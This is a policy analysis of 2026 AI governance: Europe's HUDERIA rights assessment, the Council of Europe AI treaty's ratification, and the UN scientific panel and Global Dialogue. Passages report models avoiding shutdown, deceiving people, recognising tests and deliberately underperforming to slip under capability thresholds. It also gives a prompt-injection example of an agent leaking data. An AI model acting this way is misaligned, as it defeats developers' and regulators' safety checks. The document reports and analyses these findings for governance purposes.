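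Life and security are human rights. HUDERIA's first area of concern refers to the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights and the UN's covenant on civil and political rights. The European Court of Human Rights has also applied that right to industrial hazards. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip that killed 39 people living nearby. The court held that states must regulate dangerous activities to protect life, and that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act on a known danger.

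The right to life gives a state a reason to act on a warning, so a government that knew a developer was training a dangerous model could hardly claim that human rights law was irrelevant. Turkish officials had such a warning, in an expert report on the rubbish tip two years before the explosion. A government may have no such report on an unreleased AI model. Someone would have to test the model and tell the government what they found, and HUDERIA does not oblige a developer to write a report or hand it over.

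Assessors could also combine HUDERIA with technical testing. HUDERIA allows them to use existing assessments and certifications, for example on cybersecurity, as supporting evidence, but not as a substitute for the rights assessment. The COBRA resources treat inadequate testing as a risk factor and mention independent expert evaluation. They also include questions about malicious misuse, "capability escalation" and limits that stop a system from exceeding its intended scope.

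Suppose a safety institute finds that instructions hidden in a document make the agent send out private data in 3% of attempts. Anyone can upload a document with a benefit claim. If the ministry expects 100 such attempts a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. The probability score for stolen files rises from 1 to 4, and the product from 48 to 192, which puts this harm at the top of the list. The ministry would then allow the agent to open only one file at a time and block it from sending anything outside the building.

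The technical test gives the ministry a better estimate of probability, while the rights assessment shows who would suffer and what they would need afterwards. But combining the two works only if the developer or a safety institute shares its results, and it protects people mainly from this particular agent. The reply is right that a catastrophe is a human rights matter in law, but it is only partly convincing about the method, because an assessment that starts with a planned use comes too late to deal with dangers inside the developer's laboratory.

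### How HUDERIA compares with other methods

The CAI wanted HUDERIA to work alongside other standards, including those of ISO, NIST and the EU. HUDERIA's steps are similar to the cycle in ISO 31000, but ISO defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives. The ministry could therefore record 4,000 wrongful refusals as a legal and reputational problem under ISO 31000, while under HUDERIA it has to consider them as harms to the claimants.

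The NIST framework divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It covers harms to people as well as to organisations. It deals more fully than HUDERIA with how an organisation should run its AI work as a whole, while HUDERIA's question lists cover particular rights and remedies in more detail.

The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the EU's AI Act is the closest legal equivalent to HUDERIA. As adopted in 2024, the article requires public bodies and some private companies to assess most high-risk systems before first using them. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who may be affected, what harm could result, how humans will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must also notify a regulator of the results, which HUDERIA does not require. HUDERIA gives more guidance on consulting people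 and on returning those who are harmed to the position they were in before.

Specialists are still working on the EU version. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) is a note for researchers and is not official EU guidance. It includes a gap analysis of the tools for planning an assessment and analysing risks.

### Training, pilots and evidence

According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025), about 90 people attended the first HUDERIA Academy in Strasbourg in June 2025. They came from justice ministries, data-protection authorities, ombudsman offices, security services and parliaments. That September, the Alan Turing Institute helped run a pilot workshop in Bucharest, where participants applied the method to a cybercrime scenario.

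Ukraine tried HUDERIA in its sandbox for AI and blockchain start-ups, where experts from the relevant ministries work directly with companies. Ukrainian officials told the CAI that the sandbox helps regulators see the difficulties companies face. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* (2026) describes a second expert meeting in Strasbourg, which dealt with how usable the COBRA resources were and what private companies needed.

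The CAI's mandate ended in December 2025, and the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) took over. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) set an end-of-2026 deadline for guidance on stakeholder engagement and on roles and responsibilities. AI procurement guidelines, a report on compatibility with other frameworks, and documentation templates are due a year later. The procurement guidelines could matter most for frontier AI, because a ministry about to sign a large contract has some power to demand a developer's test results.

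The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) records that members at CDNET's first meeting wanted the guidance on engagement to give more attention to people whom a system affects indirectly, and stressed that HUDERIA must be practical for smaller companies. South Korea and Egypt said it was important to align national approaches with models such as HUDERIA, and several of the civil society and industry observers said they used HUDERIA or drew on it.

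The fact that HUDERIA has been used does not show that it works. The Council's two meeting reports record attendance, activities and positive first reactions, but not whether assessors found harms they would otherwise have missed or whether anyone changed a system as a result. A fair test would have several teams assess the same system, some using HUDERIA and others the NIST framework or the EU assessment, and compare the harms they found with those that later occurred. The Council's internal oversight office began an evaluation in 2025, but it covers all of the organisation's work on AI.

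CDNET also has to set up an online platform with the OECD by June 2027 to collect examples of HUDERIA in practice. The committee's instructions mention "successful use cases" as one kind of example, but a ministry deciding whether to use HUDERIA would learn at least as much from failures.

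## September 2024 to December 2026: signing, ratifying and applying the treaty

Ministries could use HUDERIA as soon as the Council of Europe published it. Article 16 of the Framework Convention contains the duty that HUDERIA supports, but it does not yet bind anyone because too few signatories have ratified the treaty for it to enter into force.

### Signatures and ratifications

Nine states and the EU signed the treaty in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The states were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom and the United States. Montenegro signed that November, seven more states signed in 2025, and three signed in the first half of 2026. The latest was Albania on 15 June, which brought the total to 21 signatories, including the EU (Council of Europe, 2026). Only the EU has ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026 in Chișinău,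 during a session of the Committee of Ministers (Council of Europe, 2026).

On 23 October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database still listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe treaty and one ratification. According to its change log for the treaty, the database took 19 days to list the EU's ratification and 31 days to list Bosnia and Herzegovina's signature. A ratification from early October could therefore be missing, though four missing ones are very unlikely. In November Andorra's foreign minister, Imma Tor, mentioned only her country's 2024 signature, according to El Periòdic d'Andorra's *La intel·ligència artificial transforma els equilibris de poder mundial*.

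The treaty is not yet in force, although some web pages say it is. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) wrongly stated in an August 2025 update that enough countries had ratified the treaty, including the United Kingdom, France and Norway, and that it would take effect on 1 November 2025. The United Kingdom and Norway have only signed, France has not signed in its own name, and the first ratification came more than six months after that date.

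Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe member states, and none of them belongs to the EU. EU members generally may not make their own treaties that would affect common EU rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) stresses that the AI Act "fully harmonises" rules on AI, which is probably why the 27 member states left the signing to the EU. Of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not signed.

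States outside the Council of Europe have shown less interest in the treaty. Eleven of them helped to negotiate it, and five of those eleven have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

### The earliest date of entry into force

Under Article 30, the Council of Europe treaty can enter into force only after five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council, have ratified it. It then enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait.

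The EU counts as one of the five but is not a member state. Four more ratifications are therefore necessary, at least three of them from members. For example:

- If Norway, Iceland, Andorra and Uruguay ratified, the treaty would have five ratifications, three of them from members. It would enter into force.
- If Norway, Iceland, Japan and Canada ratified, it would also have five, but only two from members. It would not enter into force, even though two large economies had joined.

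If the last of the four ratified on 15 December 2026, the three months would end on 15 March 2027 and the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027. Any other day in December would give the same result, and any day in January 2027 would give 1 May. The April date is only the earliest legally possible. To meet it, four governments would have to finish ratifying within a month, and only the EU ratified in the treaty's first two years.

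The count does not depend on where companies develop frontier models. Three of Europe's smallest states and Uruguay could bring the treaty into force even if Britain and the United States did not ratify it. The treaty would still cover the whole EU, including France, where the developer Mistral is based, because agreements that the EU concludes also bind its members. But the governments with the most direct influence over frontier AI would have only a signatory's duties under it.

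Until the treaty enters into force, there is also no Conference of the Parties to question governments, and countries that did not help negotiate the treaty, such as South Korea, India and Brazil, cannot join. A state that joined on 1 April 2027 could wait until spring 2029 to submit its first report.

For frontier AI, the most important missing duty may be the one to exchange information about risks that have arisen in research. The treaty did not require any government to tell another about the series of serious incidents at AI companies in the summer of 2026. The Council of Europe's web page on the treaty lists the EU under "Parties", but strictly speaking the EU has only consented to become one.

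### Three answers on private companies

Article 3 requires each party to declare whether it will apply the treaty's duties to private companies or take other measures. Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the treaty's coverage of public and private actors can only be understood in the context of the Council of Europe, where states negotiated it. Human rights treaties mainly bind states, and governments have less experience using them to regulate companies.

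Only Norway, the EU and Ukraine have made declarations so far. The other 18 signatories may wait until they ratify.

A company with offices in Oslo, Paris and Kyiv that sold access to a frontier model in each city would face three different arrangements if the treaty applied in all three.

On the day it signed the treaty, Norway declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors. Those chapters include Article 16, so the Norwegian government would have to make sure the company managed the model's risks as that article requires. People significantly affected by the model would need a way to complain.

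The declaration binds Norway, so it would affect the company only through Norwegian law. Norway normally adopts the EU's single-market rules through the European Economic Area, so it may meet much of its promise by applying the AI Act. It could also keep the promise without setting any capability thresholds, since the treaty has none.

The EU also promised to apply Chapters II to VI, but "through the implementation of" the AI Act, and added that other EU law may contribute. Under the proposed decision on ratification, reproduced by EU Monitor, the EU would implement the treaty "exclusively" through the Act and other relevant EU law. The treaty should therefore create no new duties for a frontier developer that already complies with the Act, for example by following the code of practice.

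The EU's wording is narrower than Norway's. It refers to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU and does not mention developing them. If the company trained a model in Paris and left it on a server, the declaration would probably not apply. It might apply if the company's Paris staff then used the model to write software every day, but a regulator would still have to find a duty in the AI Act that covered the case.

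The treaty makes it harder for the EU to weaken the AI Act. A future majority in Brussels could still do so, but once the treaty was in force, the EU would have to show the other parties that its remaining law met the treaty's duties. The pressure would be diplomatic, because the Conference has no power to fine anyone.

Ukraine declared in May 2025 that it would take "other appropriate measures". These can be voluntary, so the company's Kyiv office might face nothing stricter than official guidance. Ukraine has a reason to change its declaration later, because it wants to join the EU and would have to adopt the AI Act as a member. It also excluded the territory under Russian occupation from the treaty's application until it regains control there.

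In its 2024 opinion on the draft, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe warmly welcomed the treaty but repeated that it should cover private actors. The Norwegian and EU declarations largely meet this request, but Ukraine's does not.

### What the EU's delay changes

The EU has postponed many of the rules on which its declaration relies. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive fields such as employment and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

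If the treaty entered into force on 1 April 2027, the EU would have to apply it for eight months before the AI Act's rules for benefit systems took effect, and for sixteen months before the Act's rules for products did. During the first eight months, a ministry that wanted to use an AI agent on benefit claims would not have to carry out the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment.

The EU would not necessarily break the treaty during those months. It could cite its existing data-protection and anti-discrimination laws, which give claimants some protection against automated decisions. These laws do less to satisfy the treaty on testing and on assessing a system before its first use. The EU's first report would probably be due only in 2029, when the postponed rules should be in force, so the other parties might not examine the gap while it lasted.

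The delay does not cover the Act's duties for frontier models, so for a while the EU may implement the treaty better for developers of these models than for welfare offices that use them. This is an odd result for a human rights treaty, but welcome to people who worry mainly about severe risks.

### Why some governments ratify faster than others

The EU took just over 20 months to ratify the Council of Europe treaty after signing it. The Commission proposed ratification in June 2025, and on 11 March 2026 the European Parliament agreed that the EU should conclude the treaty, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions. The EU could move fairly quickly because it had already debated the hard questions when it wrote the AI Act.

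Most other signatories still have to do that work. According to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*, North Macedonia, which signed in May 2026, will carry out an analysis before ratification and then change its national law, with experts and civil society taking part. The justice minister, Igor Filkov, praised the treaty's flexibility, which also leaves his officials to decide many things that a stricter treaty would have specified.

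**The United Kingdom** signed on the first day, when the government said the treaty would strengthen existing laws once ratified. Ministers must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the House of Commons can block ratification. A government with a majority rarely finds this difficult. Legislation is a larger problem, because Britain normally passes any laws a treaty requires before ratifying it, and ministers have not decided what they want from AI law. In July 2024 they promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but no such law has followed. They could ratify without one by declaring that Britain will use "other appropriate measures" for companies, and pointing to existing regulators and the AI Security Institute's voluntary tests. That might disappoint campaigners who want a full AI bill.

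**Switzerland** has given the clearest official commitment of the four. On 12 February 2025, six weeks before it signed, the Swiss government (the Federal Council) announced that it would ratify the treaty and change Swiss law where necessary. It wanted most of the changes to be sector-specific and asked for a draft law for public consultation by the end of 2026. Parliament then has to approve the treaty and the legislation, and opponents can force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures. Switzerland is therefore likely to ratify late even if everything goes to plan, but the necessary law should already exist by then.

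**Japan** signed on 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit. Its parliament, the Diet, normally approves treaties that require legislation. That May, the Diet passed an AI law that promotes research and asks companies to cooperate with the government but sets no penalties for refusing. The law would fit "other appropriate measures" better than the full set of duties, but Japan has not yet declared its choice or taken any other formal step on the treaty since signing. Its ratification would count towards the five required but not towards the three from member states, so it can do little to bring forward the treaty's entry into force.

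**The United States** signed under President Biden, and its signature was still listed in October 2026. To ratify a treaty, a president normally needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, which any president would struggle to get for this one. President Trump has shown no wish to try. His administration's most direct statement on the subject is still the one Michael Kratsios made in New Delhi, where he rejected global AI governance.

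The treaty would require fairly little of the United States, but one clause would be awkward for the Trump administration. Article 33 lets a federal country limit its commitments to fit its constitution, but its government must send its constituent states the provisions that fall under their jurisdiction, "with its favourable opinion", and encourage them to act. The administration would have to recommend AI rules to California while its Justice Department was preparing to challenge the state's existing ones.

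Cost is a smaller obstacle, although non-member states that become parties must help pay for the monitoring mechanism, according to a notice from the Council of Europe's Treaty Office. Leaving would be easy because a party only has to notify the Secretary General, and the withdrawal takes effect a little over three months later. This should reassure governments that fear a permanent commitment, but it also gives the other parties less to rely on, since a new president could abandon the treaty within four months.

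### The Council's other work on AI in 2026

The Council of Europe worked a good deal on AI in 2026, but little of that work directly concerned frontier models. Its parliamentarians and ministers mostly took up subjects within their usual mandate.

In April the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) approved a text on protecting copyright in the age of AI, according to forum.ad's *La sessió de primavera de l’ACPE posa de manifest el moment decisiu*. El Periòdic d'Andorra's *La delegació andorrana participa a Estrasburg en la plenària de l’APCE* reported that the agenda for the Assembly's June session included protecting democracy against risks from AI. According to a PACE summary, the Assembly's equality committee has warned that AI can make discrimination "more systematic, faster, less visible and more difficult to challenge". The committee wants stronger regulation to protect women and girls.

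The June debate came closest to the politics of frontier AI. Gerardo Giovagnoli, who leads San Marino's delegation, said in San Marino RTV's *IA, sicurezza e democrazia* that the ownership of AI and the information behind it were concentrated entirely outside Europe, and he called this a question of security and sovereignty. He was speaking shortly after hackers had attacked the Council of Europe. He also worried that people trust AI systems' answers although nobody can guarantee that they are neutral. He mainly proposed common rules and education, and did not discuss models that evade human control.

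On 4 September the Committee of Ministers also adopted a recommendation on AI literacy, according to the Russian media platform МирТесен's *Совет Европы принял рекомендации по обучению грамотному использованию искусственного интеллекта* (2026). Better-informed users may be quicker to question a wrong answer or a wrongful refusal, but they can do almost nothing about a dangerous model inside a developer's laboratory.

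In October, the Council signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft, a frontier developer, in Strasbourg (Daws, 2026). The Council of Europe (2026) describes the agreement as a framework for promoting human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its value for risk management will depend on the projects that follow. Microsoft could, for example, help the Council test HUDERIA on a real product, or give the Council's experts evidence about how models behave before release. Because the Council advises governments on how to regulate companies such as Microsoft, it would need to take care that Microsoft did not end up shaping that advice.

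In November, representatives of 30 countries met in Andorra for a conference organised by the Council's North-South Centre. They discussed the risks and opportunities of AI, focusing particularly on education and international cooperation. El Periòdic d'Andorra reported that the organisers did not plan a joint declaration but hoped participants would apply at home what they had learned.

The Council could do more about frontier AI if its members wanted to. The treaty does not require the ministers to wait until it enters into force before asking a committee to draft a protocol, such as one requiring developers to report serious dangers found in unreleased models. But governments that have not yet ratified the first treaty may be reluctant to start on a second.

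## 2025 to July 2026: the UN's scientific panel and first Global Dialogue

While governments were signing the Council of Europe's treaty, diplomats in New York were designing the two bodies that UN members had promised in the Global Digital Compact. The scientific panel would assess the evidence on AI, and governments and others would discuss it at the Global Dialogue. The talks took several months, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, without a vote.

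### Resolution 79/325

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel's main task is to write a yearly report that summarises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Panel presents this report at the Global Dialogue and may also write thematic briefs. States did not give it power to inspect companies or demand their data.

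States agreed to less than the UN's advisers had recommended in 2024. For example, they limited the Dialogue to one meeting a year, of up to two days. They also told the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Dialogue within existing resources, and encouraged donors to help. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund contributed to the Panel's first year of work.

States tightened the exclusion of military AI over successive drafts. The opening lines of an early version, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentioned the non-military domain only to describe the Compact. By 24 June, the draft stated that the resolution itself did not cover the military development or use of AI. The 17 July draft extended the exclusion to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the Assembly adopted almost the same words.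 Under the June wording, a Panel member might have argued that the exclusion applied to the resolution and not to the Panel's later work, but the final wording rules that out.

States probably wanted to protect the consensus, as they had in 2024 when they kept military AI out of two other resolutions. The limit is hard to apply to frontier AI because a model that finds flaws in software is equally useful to a bank, a criminal and an army. The Panel can assess how the bank and the criminal might use it, but not how the army might.

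States also asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the Panel can write that nobody outside the companies checks their safety thresholds, but it can't tell governments to create an inspectorate. When the Panel presented its first report in July 2026, an AFP reporter objected that climate scientists had once only described their problem too, and that this hadn't worked. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, replied that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. He cited the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the briefing. Ressa said the restraint made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

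This is a fair defence of the Panel, but it depends on the Global Dialogue finding agreement on policy, which Bengio told the reporter was the Dialogue's job. Under the resolution, however, the co-chairs of the first meeting only had to write a summary, and states do not have to look for common positions until the second meeting.

### Choosing the 40 members

The Secretary-General had to run an open call with published criteria and then propose 40 panel members to the General Assembly. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

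More than 2,600 people applied, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's technology office reviewed the applications, and about one candidate in 65 got a place. The Secretary-General proposed exactly as many people as there were seats, so the Assembly could approve his list but had little opportunity to choose between candidates.

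The Assembly appointed all 40 members in February 2026, despite opposition from the United States. The US representative said that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

The complaint about authority is weak, because the Panel has none over any company or government. The complaint about transparency is stronger. The criteria were public, but the resolution did not require the UN to explain why it chose these 40 people over the roughly 2,560 others. Despite the American objection, the Panel has two members from the United States. China and Germany also have two each, and the remaining 34 members come from 34 different countries, including Russia, Iran, Israel, Burkina Faso, and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

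### What the Panel wrote

The members met for the first time in March and published their preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Ressa said they wrote it in about a month and a half. The report's figures run to May 2026.

The Panel organised its findings into seven domains:

- AI science and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
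- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The Panel's report covers loss of control as well as crop forecasts, mistranslated medical advice and chatbots that flatter suicidal teenagers, and the Panel treats these as parts of one subject.

It did no new experiments. It drew on 386 numbered references, ranging from journal articles to preprints and companies' own web pages. It did not grade its findings by confidence, but it listed seven areas where it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including how AI affects jobs, how great the danger is that private groups will use AI to make biological weapons, and whether governance measures work. Loss of control is not on the list, although nobody has measured that risk well either.

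**Capabilities.** The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The Panel also cites a study which found that the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. If an agent can do a one-hour task today, then in two years it could do a 64-hour task at the faster rate but only an 11-hour task at the slower one.

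The Panel gives the most detail on cybersecurity. Advanced models found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In April 2026 the makers of the Firefox browser, who were using such models, fixed 423 security bugs, compared with about 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The Panel calls this a 1,000% increase, but by its own figures the increase is at least 1,300%. It probably made this mistake because it was working quickly.

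The Panel defines deception as an AI system systematically misleading people, or other systems, about what it knows, plans or can do. It says that this is increasingly common in practice, and that systems in laboratory settings have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Together, these abilities could let a model evade a capability threshold. If a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that completes half of a set of hacking tasks, a model that can complete 70% might deliberately complete only 30%, and the developer would release it without the extra safeguards.

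The Panel finds that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as developers let them act more freely. No reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. The Panel gives no probability or date for a loss of control, and does not say whether the systems of mid-2026 could escape control.

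The references for these passages are surprisingly old. The Panel cites a 2024 survey for the claim that models lie and cheat to avoid a shutdown, and a theoretical paper from 2015 for the lack of reliable methods of control. The 2015 paper cannot show what engineers could do in 2026. The conclusion may well be right, but governments that dislike it will notice how old the sources are.

Leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed risk thresholds they set themselves, but the Panel found no standard test or outside check for those thresholds. It writes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". This slightly overstates the problem in the EU, whose code of practice provides for some outside checks.

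The Panel also cautions that putting a person at the end of every process does not automatically improve the results, so people should concentrate on uncertain cases, ethical judgements and work that no machine can yet check. The Panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument, but the organisations that use them rarely measure whether they work. Attackers who hid instructions in documents tricked widely used coding agents in up to 84% of attempts.

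### Where the members disagree

Part of the Panel's job is to document scientific disagreement, and it does report disagreements among outside researchers. On the economy, for example, it cites both a forecast that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years and a scenario of full automation in which output grows roughly tenfold. It also cites American data showing that employment has fallen among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect.

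The report does not show where the panel's members disagreed. According to the disclaimer, they affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings (presumably meaning "unanimous"), and no member has to endorse every point. No member recorded a dissent by name. A government therefore cannot tell whether 39 members or 25 supported the wording on loss of control, which would be useful to know because the subject is disputed.

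The Panel sometimes went beyond the descriptive side of its mandate and made mild recommendations. It wrote that agentic AI "demands action", that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and that a UN-based platform is "one promising option" for talks between governments and frontier developers. As a UN body, the Panel is not the most neutral judge of whether the UN should host those talks.

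### What the co-chairs and the Secretary-General added

Some of the most quoted remarks about the report go further than the report does. Ressa said in the United Nations (2026) press release that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. In the report, the Panel warns of catastrophic outcomes but does not discuss human extinction. Ressa also told reporters that progress was accelerating, whereas the Panel had written "potentially accelerating".

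Ressa described the report as the minimum on which all the members agreed, "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Forty people could plausibly settle on a text this way, but her description is hard to reconcile with a disclaimer that no member has to accept every point.

The Panel notes that developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and that some forecasters expect this to speed up AI progress. Bengio went further at the same briefing, saying that some people at AI companies think systems could be designing better versions of themselves within 18 months to two years. He said he was agnostic about this, but that the scenario was plausible and the world was not ready for it.

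A reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. He said the US government had withdrawn two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, and had allowed them back the night before. Both co-chairs replied that making recommendations was not their job. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, was free to make them, and UN News (2026) quoted him as saying, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait."

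### Two assessments, one chair

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so governments received two large assessments under his leadership within five months.

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | The Panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The UK Government commissioned it | The General Assembly created the Panel |
| People | More than 100 experts gave guidance; countries and organisations nominated an advisory panel | 40 members, whom the Assembly appointed |
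| Subject | New risks from the most capable models | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Evidence | Published before December 2025 | Figures up to May 2026 |
| Control of the text | The writers | The Panel's members |

The two groups otherwise use similar methods. Both review published research, keep governments out of the drafting and leave policy to others. The *International AI Safety Report* is more useful to an official who has to design a test or judge a company's safety framework, because it concentrates on such questions. The Panel covers more of the concerns of governments without a frontier developer, such as languages that AI systems handle badly and the shortage of computing power outside the United States and China. The earlier report is more precise about loss of control. It concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for it, and the Panel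 neither repeated that conclusion nor offered a different one.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a policy discussion that July saw a convergence on AI risks, partly because of these two reports. But governments should not treat the two as independent evidence, because the Panel repeatedly cites the *International AI Safety Report*, including for the "evidence dilemma", its point about developer goodwill and its account of the ways AI can diverge from human goals. If the earlier report is wrong on one of these, the later one probably is too.

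Others questioned the Panel's independence. On 8 July Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors published a Tech Policy Press article whose title stated that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". The members have some formal protection. As UN experts on mission, they have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the staff who helped with drafting answered to the Panel on content. But a UN office coordinates the Panel's secretariat, and the list of members at the front of the report gives their countries but not their employers, so readers can't tell from it which members work for AI companies. Printing the employers and declared conflicts of interest in the next edition would be an easy improvement.

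### Two days in Geneva

The Global Dialogue met at Geneva's Palexpo centre on 6 and 7 July 2026. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired it. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights in the technology sector, welcomed the choice of two smaller countries as a move away from the Western states that usually dominate such meetings.

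CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended, as did over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 other organisations. Estimates of total attendance range from 2,200 to over 4,200 people. All 193 UN members could take part, so about 30 stayed away. Far more governments were present than at Bletchley or Seoul, and many were among the 118 countries that had been outside every major initiative two years earlier.

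The organisers had consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity here means the skills, computing power and institutions that a country needs to use and govern AI. A government with few engineers and unreliable electricity may reasonably see a rogue frontier model as a problem for other countries, although such a model could also attack its own banks.

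The agenda had four themes: opportunities and wider implications; the divide between countries with and without AI capacity; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights, including human oversight. Guterres opened the meeting by calling for a global system of AI governance and proposing a child safety pledge. He also repeated his appeal for controls on autonomous weapons, which the resolution had placed outside the Dialogue's scope. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, stressed the need for independent science and warned against a race to the bottom.

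### Safe and trustworthy AI

The organisers combined safety with "interoperability", or making different countries' rules work together. This influenced the discussion from the start. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript of the session on 7 July, begins with a comparison to travel adapters, which let a laptop work in countries with different sockets. The opening speakers spent more time on connecting national safety rules than on how strict they should be.

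Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, made the most practical proposal. She said "the world does not need more AI principles" but a common way to prove that people apply them. She wanted governments to make progress on five things before the 2027 meeting: shared terms, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. Later they could recognise one another's audits and certificates. She also called for ways to verify an AI agent's identity, trace who had given it a task and withdraw its permissions.

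Bogantes Zamora's plan would help governments understand each other's warnings. If a safety institute in one country rates a model "high risk" and a neighbouring country uses the same words for something milder, the second government may misread the warning. A common form for incident reports would let both governments see what had happened. She was in effect trying to bring back part of the incident reporting that states had left out of the Global Digital Compact.

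Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, explained why the work is difficult. His company had tried to use AI to match the requirements of different rulebooks, but the system matched the headings and not the detail. For example, "transparency" in an ISO standard meant that people could get an explanation of a model's behaviour, while under the EU's AI Act it meant that a company kept logs and other evidence, so a firm could meet one requirement and fail the other. Japan's adviser, Yoichi Iida, was more optimistic. His government had compared the G7's code for AI developers with a framework from Southeast Asian countries and found many more similarities than gaps.

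Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, asked for independent evaluation and fuller disclosure by companies. For the most severe risks, she wanted governments to take precautionary action on expert advice. She also recalled Guterres's call the day before for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. His proposal was the boldest idea on frontier AI in the opening speeches, but Guterres cannot adopt it himself. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, was careful to call his own suggestions "pathways" rather than recommendations. One was to link countries' regulatory sandboxes so that a company could test a product under several regulators at once.

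### What the co-chairs recorded

After the meeting, López and Tammsaar published a Co-Chairs' Summary, which is their account and not an agreement between states. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which they observed "emerging convergence". The first is that AI has great promise if people weigh its opportunities against its risks. The second is that divides in skills, data and computing power persist, so countries need investment and cooperation. The third is that human rights, and children's safety in particular, need attention throughout an AI system's life. The fourth is that nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to look for compatible approaches.

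Comparing these areas with what people asked for in and around the meeting shows how much of risk management dropped out.

| Idea | Who raised it | Among the four areas? |
|---|---|---|
| More capacity for developing countries | Governments, in the consultations | Yes |
| Protection of children | Guterres | Yes |
| Compatible national approaches | Costa Rica, Japan and the UN envoy | Yes |
| Common risk classes and incident reports | Costa Rica | No |
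| Baselines for frontier systems and ways to verify them | Guterres | No |
| Precaution against the most severe risks | Partnership on AI | No |
| Red lines | Civil society groups | No |

The Summary also describes the discussions, so an idea in it may be a speaker's view rather than common ground. But diplomats are most likely to quote the areas of convergence in 2027. In terms of the risk-management cycle, the co-chairs recorded agreement that risks exist and that countries need the means to deal with them. They did not record agreement on who should test a frontier model, what result would be unacceptable or who should stop it. The four areas also omit loss of control, which the Panel had highlighted a few days earlier.

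### The critics and the case for talking

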